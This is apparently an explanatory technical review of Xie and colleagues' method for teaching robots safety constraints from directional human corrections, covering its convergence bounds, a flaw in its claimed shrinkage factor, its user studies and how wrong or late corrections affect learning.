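The determinant of $H$ is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume, and each inequality keeps the ellipsoid from crossing one side. Each correction adds at most two sides. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a second-best answer. In a simulation with two weights by Xie and colleagues, each update of the hypothesis space took less than 30 milliseconds.

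### From the size of a cut to a number of corrections

For a constraint with $r$ weights, Xie and colleagues claim that a cut through this centre leaves at most a share $1-1/r$ of the hypothesis space:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_i)}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_{i-1})}\le 1-\frac1r$$

Here $\Theta_i$ is the hypothesis space after $i$ corrections, and Vol is its volume, or its area if there are two weights. The claimed limit is 50% of the space for two weights and 95% for twenty.

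The convergence theorem follows by comparing volumes. If the corrections meet both assumptions, no cut ever touches $\bar\Theta_H$, the part of the intent set for which the assumptions hold. That part contains a ball of some radius $\rho$, so the hypothesis space can never become smaller than the ball. But each correction shrinks it by at least a fixed share, so there is a limit to how many corrections there can be:

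$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\rho^r/\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

Here $\tau_r$ is the volume of the unit ball in $r$ dimensions, $\Theta_0$ is the starting box, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the robot's parameter stayed outside the intent set, the person would keep correcting until the count reached $K$, which is impossible. So the robot must find an acceptable parameter after fewer than $K$ corrections.

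Xie and colleagues test this on a simulated pendulum that must swing upright while a weighted sum of its angle and speed stays below 3. The robot must learn the two weights, which are actually 0.6 and 1. The starting box runs from −6 to 2 for each weight, giving an area of 64. The intent set is a disc of radius 0.02 around the true weights, with an area of about 0.00126. The box is about 51,000 times as large as the disc, so halving it 16 times makes it smaller than the disc. The formula gives 15.6 before rounding. Xie and colleagues give 17.28, which is the result if $\pi$ is left out of the disc's area. They report that ten simulated runs all finished within 17 corrections and call this consistent with the theory, but they are comparing the runs with the incorrect figure of 17.28.

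The bound rises quickly with the number of weights. With the pendulum's side of 8 and radius of 0.02, it is 16 corrections for two weights, 127 for five, 560 for ten and about 2,400 for twenty. Doubling the number of weights roughly quadruples the bound, because there is more volume to remove and each cut removes a smaller share of it. Xie and colleagues also simulate a two-link robot arm with five weights, each between −3 and 3, and an intent set of radius 0.2, which gives a bound of 69. Their drone game has 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. They give no radius for its intent set, but a radius of 1 would make the bound about 2,100.

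The radius $\rho$ is an assumption about the person, since every correction has to be right for every parameter in the ball. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the person's own value was 0.55 and the first "back" left $\theta$ between 0.5 and 0.563. A radius of 0.01 fits this. With a radius of 0.02, the ball would include 0.565, which allows the robot to move only 1.770 m. The robot had planned to move 1.776 m, so the safe-plan assumption would have failed for that parameter. Assuming a larger radius gives a smaller $K$, but the person must then accept a wider range of parameters and give corrections that are right for all of them.

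The theorem also bounds the number of corrections without bounding the time over which they occur. If a car never goes faster than walking pace, its passenger has no occasion to correct the weight on $v_T^2$, and that weight can stay wrong indefinitely without using up any of the $K$ corrections.

### A triangle that breaks the bound

With one weight, the factor $1-1/r$ is zero, so a single correction would have to remove the whole hypothesis space, yet a cut through the midpoint of an interval leaves half of it. The one-weight case might just have been overlooked, but the factor also fails for two weights.

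The largest ellipse in an equilateral triangle is, by symmetry, the inscribed circle, whose centre is a third of the way up from the base. A line through this centre parallel to the base cuts off a smaller triangle at the top with two-thirds of the height and width, and so four-ninths of the area. If the correction removes this smaller triangle, five-ninths of the area is left, which is more than the claimed half. The same holds for any triangle, because stretching an equilateral triangle into another shape stretches its largest ellipse too and doesn't change the shares of the area.

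The hypothesis space can easily become a triangle in practice. This happens by the second correction if the boundary of the first cut runs along a diagonal of the pendulum's square box. The safe-plan assumption may or may not remove more of the space.

For the pendulum, the effect looks small. If every cut left five-ninths of the area, the calculation would give 18.4 corrections instead of 15.6. With many weights, the effect can be much larger. According to *John Ellipsoid and the Center of Mass of a Convex Body* (2016), some high-dimensional regions have a centre of gravity almost as far from the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside them as the region can extend. Nearly all of such a region lies on one side of a suitable plane through the ellipsoid's centre. Since the volume of a convex region falls off at least exponentially away from its bulk, the share on the other side eventually becomes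 far smaller than $1/r$ as $r$ grows. So the factor also fails for all sufficiently large $r$, though this argument does not show how large $r$ must be.

Xie and colleagues don't prove the factor but take it "directly" from *The method of inscribed ellipsoids* (Tarasov, Khachiyan and Èrlikh, 1988). Boyd's slides also give the factor without proof, introducing it with "can show". But the abstract of *The method of inscribed ellipsoids* describes the method as optimal in the order of its number of iterations. That would be an odd description of a bound that grows with the square of $r$, since the bound for the centre of gravity method grows only in proportion to $r$.

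### Measuring the ellipsoid instead

The explanation is in a four-page sequel, *An Inequality for the Volume of Inscribed Ellipsoids* (Khachiyan, 1990). It proves that after any cut through the centre of a region's largest inscribed ellipsoid, the largest ellipsoid in the remaining piece has at most 0.844 times the volume of the original ellipsoid, in any number of dimensions. Khachiyan mentions that the 1988 paper had proved the same inequality with 0.888. The volume of the region itself need not shrink by the same factor.

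The proof works by contradiction. Let $E$ be the largest ellipsoid in the whole region and $F$ the largest in the remaining piece. The centre of $E$ is on the cut, so it is not inside $F$, and the two ellipsoids have different centres. If $F$ were nearly as large as $E$, a blend of the two would also fit in the region and would be larger than $E$, which is impossible. To make this exact, Khachiyan chooses coordinates in which the centres of $E$ and $F$ are $a$ and $-a$ and the matrices that stretch them are inverses of each other. The blend then has $\sqrt{1+\|a\|^2}$ times the geometric mean of their volumes. Since it can't be larger than $E$,

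$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(F)}{\mathrm{vol}(E)}\le\frac{1}{1+\|a\|^2}$$

This is enough unless $a$ is very short, which can happen only if $E$ is greatly elongated in these coordinates. Khachiyan handles that case with another lemma, and the factor 0.844 comes from the worst combination of length and elongation. He suspects that the best possible factor is about 0.824.

This repairs the convergence theorem. The ball of radius $\rho$ in the intent set is itself an ellipsoid inside the hypothesis space, so the largest ellipsoid can never be smaller than that ball. If the starting box has sides of equal length $s$, its largest ellipsoid is a ball of radius $s/2$. The factor $\tau_r$ cancels, and the number of corrections is at most

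$$\frac{r\,\ln(s/2\rho)}{-\ln 0.844}$$

The table compares this with the original formula and with the limit that Boyd's 37% would give if the robot used the centre of gravity instead.

| Example | Weights | Claimed bound, factor $1-1/r$ | Proved bound, ellipsoid centre | Proved bound, centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, radius 0.02 | 2 | 16 | 63 | 24 |
| Two-link arm, radius 0.2 | 5 | 69 | 80 | 34 |
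| Drone game, assumed radius 1 | 20 | 2,100 | 530 | 230 |

The proved bound is about four times the claimed one for the pendulum and about a quarter of it for the drone. The repaired bound grows only in proportion to the number of weights, if the side and the radius stay the same. With two or three weights, the centre of gravity is easy to compute and has the better guarantee, so there is little reason beyond convenience to use the ellipsoid.

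The whole hypothesis space also still shrinks exponentially. A convex region fits inside the largest ellipsoid it contains once that ellipsoid is enlarged $r$ times about its centre, so the region's volume is at most $r^r$ times the ellipsoid's. A single cut may remove very little of the region, but over many corrections the region must shrink as the ellipsoid does.

These figures are calculated for the worst possible cut every time, so they don't predict how many corrections a person will need. People in the drone game typically succeeded with far fewer.

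### When the right answer is outside the box

The convergence theorem requires the starting box to contain $\bar\Theta_H$. An engineer can try to ensure this by choosing a very large box, which raises the bound only slightly because the bound depends on the logarithm of the box's size. Doubling every side of the pendulum's box adds about eight corrections to the proved bound. If the intent set is only partly in the box, the theorem still applies with a smaller ball that fits in the overlap.

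Suppose instead that the passenger wants a gap of five metres and the engineer allowed for at most three. The corrections never empty the hypothesis space, so they never reveal the mistake that way. The robot's parameter is strictly inside both the hypothesis space and the safe-plan half-space, and the boundary of the direction half-space passes through it. At least half of some small ball around the parameter therefore survives each correction.

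By the misspecification theorem, if $\bar\Theta_H$ lies entirely outside the box and the corrections continue forever, the hypothesis space converges to a set of zero volume on the boundary of the box. The passenger who wants five metres keeps asking for more room, and the robot's gap gradually increases towards three metres.

The volume must go to zero because the corrections never stop. To see why the limit must be on the edge of the box, suppose that some point in the interior of the box satisfied every correction. The ball of acceptable parameters outside the box also satisfies every correction, and each correction keeps a convex set, so every line segment from the point to the ball satisfies every correction too. These segments form a solid cone with its tip at the point. The part of the cone near the tip is inside the box and has positive volume, which contradicts the volume going to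 zero. The argument doesn't depend on how fast the volume goes to zero, so it holds for Khachiyan's factor as well as for $1-1/r$.

Nobody can give infinitely many corrections, so Xie and colleagues use a practical test. After $K-1$ corrections, the algorithm reports a misspecification failure if any weight is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its upper or lower limit. They demonstrate this on the pendulum with a box from −1 to 0.8 for each weight, which excludes the true second weight of 1. The parameter moved towards the edge, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh correction. By their formula, the algorithm would have stopped after the eleventh correction with a radius of 0.02, but stopping after the seventh corresponds to a radius of roughly 0.06 to 0.09.

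The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't connect $\epsilon$ to $K$, and a misspecified run could still be too far from the edge to trigger the alarm when the algorithm checks. The test can also raise a false alarm, because an acceptable parameter may be near the edge. This becomes more likely as the number of weights grows. If $\epsilon$ is 1% of a side and the right parameter is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, it is close enough to some edge to trigger the alarm 4% of the time with two weights and 33% of the time with twenty. Xie and colleagues write only that misspecification is "likely" when the alarm is triggered.

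Xie and colleagues could never have run the test in their two simulated games with human participants, because they ended any trial that went beyond 25 corrections. Both games have 20 weights and a box with equal sides, so their formula would give a $K$ of 342 even if the ball of acceptable parameters were as wide as the box. The certificate played no part in how trials ended. A trial succeeded once the drone or the arm reached its targets without a collision, and participants could give up if they thought the robot was beyond correcting.

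### When no box would be big enough

The misspecification theorem assumes that some ball of parameters, inside or outside the box, is consistent with every correction. If so, a larger box would fix the misspecification. But misspecification often comes from a missing feature, and then there may be no such ball.

In the earlier example, the engineer left out $v_T^2$ and the car could learn only a fixed gap. Suppose the gap can be anywhere from 0 to 12 m, and the passenger wants about 10 m at speed but only 2 m when parking. The car starts with a gap of 6 m, and on a fast road the passenger says "brake" in good time, while the plan still ends more than 12 m from the wall. This leaves gaps from 6 to 12 m, and the car tries 9 m. It then stops much too far from the wall when parking, the passenger says "go on", and the range narrows to between 6 and 9 m. If fast driving and parking continue to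 alternate, the gap goes to 7.5 m, then 8.25 m, and settles at around 8 m, which is too small at speed and much too large when parking. It is also far from the edge of the box, so the algorithm's test does not detect the problem and the algorithm returns this gap.

The convergence theorem offers a better test than the one Xie and colleagues use. It guarantees that a person whose corrections meet the assumptions will be satisfied before the robot has used up its $K$ corrections. If the corrections run out and the person is still unhappy, then some assumption was false or the assumed radius was too large, regardless of where the parameter ended up. (If $K$ was computed with the claimed factor, it may also have been too small.) The robot can detect a problem before reaching $K$ by checking after each correction whether a ball of radius $\rho$ still fits in the hypothesis space, which is the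 easy largest-ball problem from Boyd's slides. Once the ball no longer fits, no intent set of that size in the box agrees with the corrections. For the car, this happens as soon as the range of possible gaps is narrower than $2\rho$.

This would show that something was wrong without identifying the cause, which might be a missing feature, a box that was too small, an unusually demanding passenger, or a single mistaken correction.

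Some missing features don't produce even this much evidence. Suppose the passenger wants the car to move left, away from a row of parked bicycles, and the constraint contains only the distance to the wall and the speed. Moving slightly left changes neither. It doesn't change the cost either, to a first approximation, because the plan was already optimal. The direction inequality therefore becomes $0\le 0$, which every parameter satisfies, and repeating the correction removes nothing from the hypothesis space. The shrinkage results don't apply, because they require a boundary and this inequality doesn't define one. In the earlier method for learning objectives, Jin and colleagues required each correction to be a strict improvement by the person's own weights, which would exclude such a correction. That requirement keeps the theorem valid, but the method still can't learn what the passenger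 wants from this correction.

### Learning fast and staying safe

Neither theorem guarantees that the robot is safe while it learns. Before it reaches the intent set, it acts on whichever parameter is in the middle of the hypothesis space, which is not a particularly cautious choice.

In the one-dimensional example, $\theta$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the robot started with an estimate of 0.5 and a plan to move 1.776 m. Suppose the person's value is 0.8, which means the robot may move at most 1.25 m. The first plan then goes about half a metre too far, so the safe-plan assumption is false from the start and the theorem doesn't apply, even though 0.8 is well inside the allowed range. Pressing stop would give the robot no information about $\theta$, and saying "back" would make it restrict $\theta$ to values below 0.563, which excludes the correct value.

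A robot could start from a cautious parameter such as 0.9 instead. The person would then say "forward", which corrects a safe plan, but the direction half-space would remove only the tenth of the box above 0.9. A correction when starting from the middle removes at least half. The guarantee on the number of corrections depends on using a central parameter, but a parameter near the cautious end is safer during learning.

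Xie and colleagues partly avoid this conflict by choosing an asymmetric box. In the drone game, where larger weights make the constraint stricter, the range of −80 to 100 starts every weight at 10, which is strict enough to keep the drone away from the gate. The first parameter is therefore both central and cautious. After that, the cuts move the centre, and neither proof guarantees that it stays at least as cautious as the person wants.

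The proofs also assume that the car's model of its own motion is accurate. The car calculates each cut from its planned trajectory, but the passenger reacts to its actual motion. If the car plans to brake at 5 m/s² on a road that allows only 4 m/s², it gets closer to the wall than planned, and the passenger asks for more room. The car then interprets this correction as a preference for larger gaps. The learned constraint may suit this passenger on this road, but the same weights could be too cautious or not cautious enough on another road.

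Even with a perfect model and flawless corrections, the convergence theorem guarantees only that the robot will find a parameter the person accepts. That parameter may still be unsafe if the person forgot a hazard, such as a cyclist behind the car.

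## Tests with simulated and human teachers

Xie and colleagues tested their method first with a computer program simulating the human teacher, and then with students. The program used a known constraint, so they could measure how closely the robot's learned constraint matched it. They could not look up the constraint a student had in mind, so they measured whether the robot completed its task, which it can do even when the constraint it has learned is partly wrong.

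### Simulated teachers

The first test uses the pendulum from the previous section, with a program as the teacher. At each control step, the program compares the robot's plan with the true constraint. If the margin is less than 0.25, the program has a 30% chance of issuing a correction. It calculates the direction from the true weights, so its corrections are always correct. In 50 runs, the robot needed an average of 11.76 ± 2.14 corrections to get within 0.02 of the true weights.

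Xie and colleagues compared this with a method that also uses the size of each correction. That method treats the correction as a measurement of the downhill gradient of the person's penalised cost, and adjusts the weights until the robot's gradient matches. It needed 240.38 ± 120.70 corrections, about twenty times as many.

Much of this gap may come from the learning rate, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.02 for the size-based method. That method adjusts its weights with Adam, a standard optimiser that usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. Xie and colleagues' own method started from the middle of the box, at (−2, −2). If the size-based method also started there and made one update per correction, its second weight needed about 150 updates to move the three units to its true value of 1, however informative the corrections were. The best of the 50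 runs took more than 160. The experiment shows that cutting is fast, but a higher learning rate might have made the size-based method much faster too.

The tests also included an adapted method that learns from where people object and ignores the direction of the correction. It assumes that objections become more likely as a motion gets closer to the limit, and fits the weights to 15 motions that the simulated teacher corrected. It failed when the teacher began objecting far from the limit. The cutting method found the right weights however early the teacher objected, which is useful because some people are more nervous than others.

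The theorems depend on the robot using the centre of the largest ellipsoid in the hypothesis space, but for the pendulum this choice made little difference to the number of corrections. When the robot used a random point in the hypothesis space instead, it needed 11.88 ± 3.50 corrections, which is about the same average as with the centre but a larger spread. Picking random points also took about 25% more computing time. Xie and colleagues expect the ellipsoid's advantage to be larger with more weights, but they tested this only with two. They also varied $\gamma$, which sets how far the plan stays inside the constraint, from 0.01 to 10, and the number of corrections stayed about the same.

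In a harder test, a simulated two-link arm had to reach through a narrow corridor between obstacles. The method learned the constraint's five weights within 25 to 30 corrections. A map of the learned constraint looked almost identical to a map of the true one.

The setup of both tests favoured the method. The robot test used the same features that defined the true constraint, so the learned constraint could always match it exactly. The pendulum restarted at a random angle and speed whenever it broke the constraint or came near its target, so the teacher saw it approach the limit from many different states.

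Real people also intervene at different times than this program does. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, and the quality of its latest action hardly predicted when they would step in. Once in control, they often acted worse than a well-trained robot would have.

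The researchers ranked six learning algorithms by how well they worked with real people, then with each of three kinds of simulated person. The simulated ranking matched the real one exactly when the simulated person reacted to stalled progress, and less closely otherwise. The teachers in these tests took over the controls completely, whereas Xie and colleagues' teachers only indicate a direction. Still, a result such as 11.76 corrections may depend on how the simulated teacher behaves.

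### Students at the keyboard

For the tests with people, Xie and colleagues recruited 15 students at Arizona State University, 13 men and two women, none of whom had used the system before. Each student had two practice attempts and then played two simulated games for ten trials each.

In the drone game, the student taught a drone to fly through a narrow gate. The student could see the gate, but the controller knew only roughly how far away it was. In the arm game, the student taught a robot arm to put its gripper through a slot between two bars. The rest of the arm could pass through the bars without penalty.

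The students corrected both robots with a keyboard. In a later test on a real arm, participants corrected the robot by hand while it learned to pour water. The table shows what counted as success in each test. The numbers of corrections are averages over successful trials only.

| Test | What counted as success | Most corrections allowed | Success rate | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
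| Drone game | Six flights in a row through the gate to different targets, without a collision | 25 | 89.3% ± 7.7% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Arm game | The gripper reaches different targets without hitting the slot's frame | 25 | 89.3% ± 11.2% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Real pouring arm | More than 50 g of water in the sink, once the participant was satisfied with the motion | 15 | 84.0% ± 16.7% | 6.88 ± 3.26 |

The success rate of 89.3%, or 134 of 150 trials, was the same in both games. The corrections clearly made a difference, because the drone cannot reach the gate under its initial constraint. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to wrong corrections.

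With 15 people, the averages are reasonably precise. Treating each student's success rate as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94% for the drone and 83% to 96% for the arm. These intervals apply only to similar students playing the same two games, and by the tenth trial the students were no longer beginners.

Six flights in a row without a crash is a fairly easy test for a safety constraint. A drone that crashed on one flight in ten would still pass 53% of the time, and if it crashed, the student could correct the constraint and try again. The test is good at catching constraints that usually fail but would miss many that fail occasionally.

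The number of corrections varied much more for the drone than for the arm. Xie and colleagues suggest that the drone's longer flights gave students more freedom over where and when to correct it. But the drone's standard deviation of 10.6 is surprisingly large, since the highest possible value is about 12 when the average is 15.7 and no trial can have more than 25 corrections. Unless the limit was loosely applied, most successful trials must have needed either very few corrections or nearly all 25, with few close to the average.

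### The half-learned gate

Most students taught the drone to fly through the gate, but the drone learned only the gate's top edge. The drone started near the ground, at a height of 0.5, and all three targets were at a height of 9 on the far side of the gate. It was therefore always climbing when it reached the gate, and the students mostly corrected it near the top.

The drone's constraint has 20 features, each a smooth bump centred on a point in the plane of the gate. Ten are spread across the width and ten over heights from 0 to 10. A large positive weight on a bump makes the area around it forbidden, and a negative weight makes that area easier to enter. A bump has little effect on plans that stay far from it, since its effect five units away is about 0.6% of its effect at the centre.

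Corrections at the top edge gave the drone little information about the bottom edge. When a plan passes near the top of the gate, the features for the lowest bumps are almost zero, so the resulting cut puts almost no limit on their weights. If no cut narrows a weight's range, its value at the centre of the ellipsoid stays at about 10, where it started. The weights of the lowest bumps therefore mostly reflect the engineer's choice of box, even after a successful trial.

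Xie and colleagues averaged the weights from all the successful trials and mapped the resulting constraint. The learned boundary followed the gate's top edge but not its bottom edge. They expect the drone to fail if it has to reach a target below the gate. It might hit the gate or not fly through it at all. Because the map shows an average, it may hide differences in how much of the gate each student taught the drone.

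The students had no reason to object to the missing bottom edge, since the drone never flew near it. They were satisfied with the flights they saw, and the algorithm has no other criterion for stopping. A student who saw the same drone fly towards a low target might have started correcting it again. The learned parameter can therefore be outside the student's intent set even after the student stops correcting.

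The high success rate shows that the drone can reach targets like the ones it trained on. This is much weaker evidence than the pendulum result, where Xie and colleagues compared the learned weights with the true ones. They suggest adding lower targets so that people correct the drone around the whole gate, which should help with the bottom edge. For a real robot, though, someone has to think of the situations missing from its training, which is close to the engineer's original problem of writing the constraint by hand.

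### Pouring water

The pouring test used a real Franka arm holding a watering pot. The arm had to move about 87 cm sideways and pour water into a sink on the way, without being given the sink's exact position or size. Each participant did five trials. Unlike the keyboard studies, this test required the method to work with corrections made by hand, with noisy signals and possible delays between the correction and the recorded position of the arm.

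Xie and colleagues describe one trial. After two corrections, the arm tilted the pot but spilled the water. After three, it poured the water into the sink, but the participant didn't like the height and angle of the pot. After five, the participant was satisfied.

The success rate was slightly lower than in the games, but each participant had only five trials, so a single failure lowers their rate by 20 percentage points. Xie and colleagues suggest that people unused to robots were cautious around a real one, which made some of their corrections ineffective. They think participants needed fewer corrections because the task was more forgiving and the arm was easier to see in person than on a screen. The lower limit on corrections may also have reduced the average, since a trial that needed 18 corrections could count towards it in the games but would have been a failure here.

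The success criterion is a bigger problem. They chose pouring because spilling could be dangerous if the liquid were corrosive or toxic, but they counted a trial as successful if more than 50 g of water ended up in the sink. An arm that poured 60 g into the sink and 60 g onto the floor would meet this criterion. The participant had to approve the motion first, but the nozzle was sealed during learning, so they had to judge from the pot's movement whether it would spill. Weighing the water that missed the sink would have been a more direct test of safety.

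### What the tests leave out

None of these tests compares the learned constraint with one written by an engineer. For the gate, an engineer could measure and specify all four edges in a few minutes, including the bottom one. The game hides the gate's position from the controller so that there is something to learn. That is reasonable for testing the algorithm, but the 89.3% result doesn't show whether learning is better than measuring. Pouring would be a fairer comparison, since a good constraint for it is harder to write. Researchers could give an engineer as much time to write one as the participants spent correcting the arm, then compare the spills.

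The people in these tests also taught the robot with only one method, whereas Jin and colleagues had asked their volunteers to use both directional and sized corrections. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a study of how people take over from a robot arm, also had 15 participants, but each tried two methods, in an order that varied between people. Fifteen participants can be enough for a useful comparison of this kind.

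Larger studies are possible. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) analyses 3,585 physical corrections from 120 people at a university. The robot in that study only appeared to learn and followed a fixed path, so the data can show how people correct a robot but not how well they can teach one.

As of December 2026, no independent group seems to have published a replication of the tests by Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues later tested a related cutting method on six simulated tasks, but the robots learned rewards instead of constraints, and the preferences they learned from came from a computer program.

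*Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (Barron and Zhang, 2025), from Apple, uses the same kind of feedback to find which part of a planner's cost is causing unwanted behaviour. This is often hard to tell, because the cost can have dozens of parts. An expert gives a correction such as "slower", and the method calculates whether each part pushes the plan towards slower motion or away from it. The engineer can then change the weights or redesign the part responsible. The method also calculates how changes in the robot's actions would affect its later states, so it can accept corrections to position or speed, which Xie and colleagues avoid. It can identify an existing constraint that is blocking the change the expert wants, but it doesn't learn new constraints.

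Other researchers have tested different kinds of safety feedback on real drones. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses stop signals to make a quadcopter's model predictive controller more cautious. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), a pilot edits recordings of the forces felt through the controls, and the system learns from these edits how strongly to push back near different obstacles. The researchers have yet to run a full user study of this system.

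## What happens when a correction is wrong, late or inconsistent

The hypothesis space only shrinks, so once a correction has removed the parameter a person has in mind, no later correction can restore it. The convergence theorem assumes that corrections are right on average, but the published algorithm cuts the hypothesis space after every correction. Xie and colleagues name wrong corrections as the main reason for the failed trials in their user studies. In one failed drone trial, the student wrongly pressed "up" at the start and could not correct the drone's flight afterwards.

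### One wrong key

A single mistaken correction can push a plan past the person's limit, as happens with the robot that chooses only how far to move. Its guess for $\theta$ is 0.5 and it plans to move 1.776 m. The person's value is 0.55, which allows 1.82 m. The plan is within that limit, but the person would like a little more room and should say "back". They say "forward" by mistake. The robot then removes every value above 0.5, including 0.55, so its guess can never rise above 0.5. Its next guess is 0.25 and its next plan is 1.975 m, about 16 cm past the person's limit. It takes four correct "backs" to bring the plan inside the limit again.

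The lasting harm is small here because 0.5 is close to 0.55. In other cases, a wrong cut can leave only parameters that the person would never accept. The robot's parameter then drifts towards the wrong cut, much as it drifts towards the edge of a box that is too small. The misspecification test doesn't detect this because it compares the parameter only with the sides of the original box.

If each correction has a 5% chance of being reversed, the probability that 16 corrections never rule out the right parameter is $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%. With a 10% chance of reversal, it is 19%. Successful drone trials averaged about 16 corrections, and 89.3% of all trials succeeded. Many trials probably succeeded despite a mistake or two, because many different sets of weights can get the drone through the gate. If a single wrong key always ruined a trial, the students would have had to press the wrong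 key less than 1% of the time to succeed that often. Xie and colleagues say that the failures usually followed "too many" wrong corrections.

Averaging several corrections before each cut would make wrong cuts less likely. Suppose the robot kept its plan until the person had corrected it three times, then followed the majority. With a 5% error rate, the chance of a wrong cut would fall to about 0.7%, and the right parameter would survive 16 cuts 89% of the time. But this would take 48 corrections instead of 16, and the robot would keep repeating a plan the person had already objected to.

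### Objecting too late

A correction in the right direction can still rule out the correct value if it comes after the plan has exceeded the person's limit. Suppose the person's value is 1, so the robot may move at most 1 m, but it plans to move 1.776 m. When the person says "back", the safe-plan assumption again removes every value above 0.563, including the correct one. Further "back" corrections raise the guess towards 0.563, but the plan never falls below 1.64 m, which is 64 cm too far.

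The safe-plan half-space causes all of this damage. The direction half-space only requires $\theta$ to be at least 0.5, which $\theta = 1$ satisfies. If the robot used the direction half-space alone, four "backs" would bring its plan down to 0.98 m. More generally, the linear form of the direction inequality keeps the person's parameter after a late correction as long as the correction makes the plan safer and gives up some task progress.

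A robot could therefore drop the safe-plan half-space whenever it suspects that a correction came late, for example because the person pressed the emergency stop straight afterwards. It would learn less from that correction, which in the example would leave half of the hypothesis space instead of 6%. The limit on the number of corrections would stay the same, because it depends only on the boundary through the current parameter.

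### How often people are wrong or late

Nobody seems to have measured how often people reverse a directional safety correction, but related mistakes have been measured. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared each person's action with the action the robot would have taken at the same moment. The person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up farther from completing its task than when the person took control. If directional corrections were right only 70% of the time, the right parameter would remain after 16 corrections in about one of every 300 attempts. The comparison is harsh, though, because these people were steering a gripper in three dimensions, and the researchers scored progress on the task, not safety.

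In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. For half of them the robot headed for the right hole 75% of the time, and for the other half only 25%. People failed to correct 11.3% of the bad robot's errors but only 2.8% of the good robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the good robot's successful attempts, compared with 2.0% of the bad robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

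They consider missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones, because a robot may treat silence as approval. For the cutting method, unnecessary corrections are more harmful, because they cut through the current parameter, while silence removes nothing from the hypothesis space. If people are most likely to correct a good robot unnecessarily, they are most likely to do so near the end of learning, when its parameter is already acceptable.

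People also tend to object late. When the robot moved in an efficient or easily readable way, participants corrected the good robot with about 15% of its path left on average, and the bad one with only 4% to 5% left. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, a related study with 120 people, reports first corrections at every stage of the motion. But in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) kept only the corrections from the first 90% of the motion, which left 876 of what appear to be the same 3,585, so most corrections may have come in the last tenth. A shape above the wrong hole does no harm until the robot lets go, so these participants could safely wait. People supervising something dangerous might react sooner.

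Corrections also depend on the supervisor's experience. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices supervising an exploring robot relied on clear signs to decide when to intervene, such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress. A robot moving steadily towards a hazard shows neither of these signs.

Showing people what the robot is about to do can help them correct it in time. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that draws the next 1.5 seconds of the gripper's planned path in the room, so they can take over before the robot makes a mistake. With five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70.3% for one kind of robot policy and 76.9% for another, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% for an established method without a preview. The new method also trained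 the robots differently, so the preview may explain only part of the gain. A model predictive controller already computes a plan at every step, which could be shown to operators in the same way, and the safe-plan assumption is about this plan.

### Looser cuts and filters

Xie and colleagues suggest two ways to make their method more tolerant of mistakes, and leave both for future work. One is to add a slack term $\sigma\ge 0$ to the direction assumption:

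$$\langle \bar{\mathbf a},-\nabla B(\xi_i,\theta_H)\rangle+\sigma\ \ge 0$$

A correction may then make the plan slightly worse by the person's standard without removing the person's parameter. The boundary of each cut is still flat, but it no longer passes through the robot's current parameter, so the cut removes less.

In the one-dimensional example, keeping the value 0.55 after the mistaken "forward" would require a slack of about 1.95. But a slack of only 0.45 is enough to stop a correct "back" from removing any values through the direction half-space, and with that slack a mistaken "forward" would keep values up to about 0.53. So slack mainly protects people who almost agree with the robot. They may also be the most likely to give the wrong direction, since the choice makes little difference to them.

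Slack also makes the size of a correction matter again. Doubling the correction doubles the first term but leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, so the robot would have to scale all corrections to the same length. Slack doesn't help with late corrections either, because their error is in the safe-plan half-space.

The other suggestion is a statistical filter that discards suspect corrections before the robot makes a cut. Wrong corrections are hard to identify because they never contradict the earlier ones when they arrive. Each boundary passes through the current parameter, which is inside the hypothesis space, so a correction and its opposite would each leave some parameters in the space. Evidence against a wrong correction builds up later, as correct corrections keep pushing the parameter towards the boundary it created. A filter would have to wait for this evidence, ask the person again, or use other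 clues. It might also wrongly discard the only correction about a particular hazard.

### Voting on a batch of answers

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie and colleagues tolerate mistakes by making one cut from a whole batch of answers. Their robot learns a reward, which it tries to maximise, and each answer says which of two motions a person prefers. Let $R_\theta(\xi)$ be the total reward of the motion $\xi$ under the parameter $\theta$. If the person prefers $\xi_j^+$ to $\xi_j^-$, an accurate parameter should give $\xi_j^+$ at least as much reward. The *voting function* counts how many of the $N$ answers in a batch a parameter agrees with:

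$$V(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[R_\theta(\xi_j^+)\ge R_\theta(\xi_j^-)\big]$$

The bracket contributes one if the inequality holds and zero otherwise. A hard cut keeps only the parameters with all $N$ votes, and the paper proves that a single false answer then removes the right parameter for good. The more cautious version assumes that at most a share $q$ of the answers in a batch, rounded up to a whole number, are false. It keeps every parameter with

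$$V(\theta)\ \ge\ \lfloor(1-q)N\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten answers and $q=0.2$, eight votes are enough. The proof that the right parameter survives is short. Every true answer is a vote for it, and there are at least $\lfloor(1-q)N\rfloor$ true answers.

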